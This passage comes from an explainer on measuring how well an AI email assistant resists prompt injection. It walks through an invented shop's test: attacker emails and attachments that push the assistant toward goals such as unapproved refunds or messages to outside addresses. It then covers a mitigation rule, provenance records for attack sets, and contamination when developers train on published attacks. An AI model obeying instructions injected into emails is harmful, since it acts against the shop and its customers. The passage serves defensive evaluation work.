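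Each result is useful on its own. All six of Ben's successes used the same template and goal, so he has found one weakness, which the shop should add to its regression test after fixing it. Anna's 5% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%, but her three successes all arrived in attachments, so the shop should look there next. Chloe's 15% shows that techniques already in circulation work on this assistant, but it comes only from attacks that had succeeded against another assistant, and adapting them to new goals may have weakened them.

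David's result matters most for the launch, though it assumes an attacker who can test many emails and see what the assistant does with each. A stranger would not normally see this, and sending the shop 100 strange emails might attract attention. But if the shop bought the assistant from a company that sells it to anyone, an attacker could buy a copy, practise on it in private and send the shop only the email that worked.

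The shop can combine the tests by goal. Chloe reached one goal that David's search missed, and Ben and Anna added no others, so the four testers together reached 15 of the 20. This total will grow with more testing, so the shop should report how much effort went into it. Chloe's extra goal also shows that David's attacker model overlooked a working attack. If Ben's stock emails had reached several goals that David had missed, the shop would have had good reason to replace the attacker model before trusting its results.

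The manager then adds a rule that staff must approve any message to an address other than the customer's own. When David replays the attacks that had worked, they all fail. His new search, with the same budget, reaches three goals, all involving refunds, which the rule doesn't cover. The testers also run 200 ordinary emails to check that the assistant still does its job, and it handles 186 correctly, compared with 190 before. The shop can now launch the assistant without the power to approve refunds, a decision with a better basis than an average could give.

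### A short provenance record

A reader who sees only the 15% in Chloe's row cannot tell what kind of attacker it represents. A record with nine entries, like the following one for her invented set, would supply most of the missing information.

| Entry | Chloe's contest attacks |
|---|---|
| Authors | 85 contestants, ten of whom wrote half the attacks |
| Target and date | Email assistants from three companies, October 2026; adapted to the shop's goals in November |
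| Feedback | Contestants saw each reply and a verdict |
| Incentives | A prize for each new goal reached, nothing for repeats |
| Selection | Successful attacks only |
| Deduplication | Merged at a similarity of 0.90, which reduced 310 attacks to 120 |
| Judge | In the contest, a language model; in the shop's test, a program that checks actions |
| Publication status | Private, shared under an agreement |
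| Possible use in training | The company behind the shop's model sponsored the contest and received the attacks that beat its own assistant |

The last entry matters because, if the company trained its model on those attacks, the 15% may understate how often equally good new attacks would work. The shop can check by comparing the success rates of attacks the company received and attacks it did not.

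The record describes only the attacks, so the report also needs to state the model's version, its settings, the safeguards in use and the number of attempts. Settings are easy to get wrong. Gray Swan found that some test runs for earlier Anthropic system cards were labelled as having step-by-step reasoning switched off but had used it, because the default had changed. The September card corrected the error.

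Provenance records can also show that two tests are less independent than they seem. Gray Swan runs the contests, builds the benchmark from them and trains Shade partly on contestants' techniques, so a model that does well on both the benchmark and Shade has passed two related tests. Low success rates for attackers from a different company, or for GPT-Red, would be stronger evidence of robustness than a good result in another round of the same contest.

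### Private and public test sets

Developers cannot train on attacks they have never seen, so a private set stays informative for longer. Reflection's cybersecurity evaluation used unpublished challenges from the testing company Irregular, so Beam could not have memorised published solutions. Anthropic keeps its browser test environments out of training, which also protects against memorisation, but readers have to trust that Anthropic does this.

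Keeping attacks secret makes mistakes harder to find. Gray Swan caught its own error with the reasoning settings, which a reader could hardly have noticed from the published percentages alone. Outsiders also can't check whether the judge was reliable or whether half the attacks were variations on one idea. Reflection plans to publish its own safety test suite, which will let others look for such faults but also let every later developer train on it. A high score from a model released in 2027 will therefore mean less than Beam's does.

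Renewed contests offer a compromise, because organisers can replace attacks before developers have much time to learn them. Each renewal breaks the comparison with earlier scores, as it did for Opus 5, so testers need to run some older models on the new set. Organisers could publish the attacks they retire. Researchers could then check old results, and developers who trained on the retired attacks would gain no direct advantage on the current test. Publication would still help people attack systems that have not been updated, which is a reason to delay it and to withhold the most dangerous attacks.

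Publishing a random half of an attack set would show how much publication affects measured robustness. Suppose the organisers of a contest randomly divide 400 different attacks into two halves, keeping near-duplicates together, and publish one half. A year later, 4 of the 200 published attacks (2%) and 18 of the 200 private ones (9%) succeed against a new model. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, so the model has probably learned from the published attacks, and 9% is the better estimate of how often similar attacks it has not seen would succeed. The 95 public attacks from the Arena cannot be used for this comparison because the organisers did not choose them at random.
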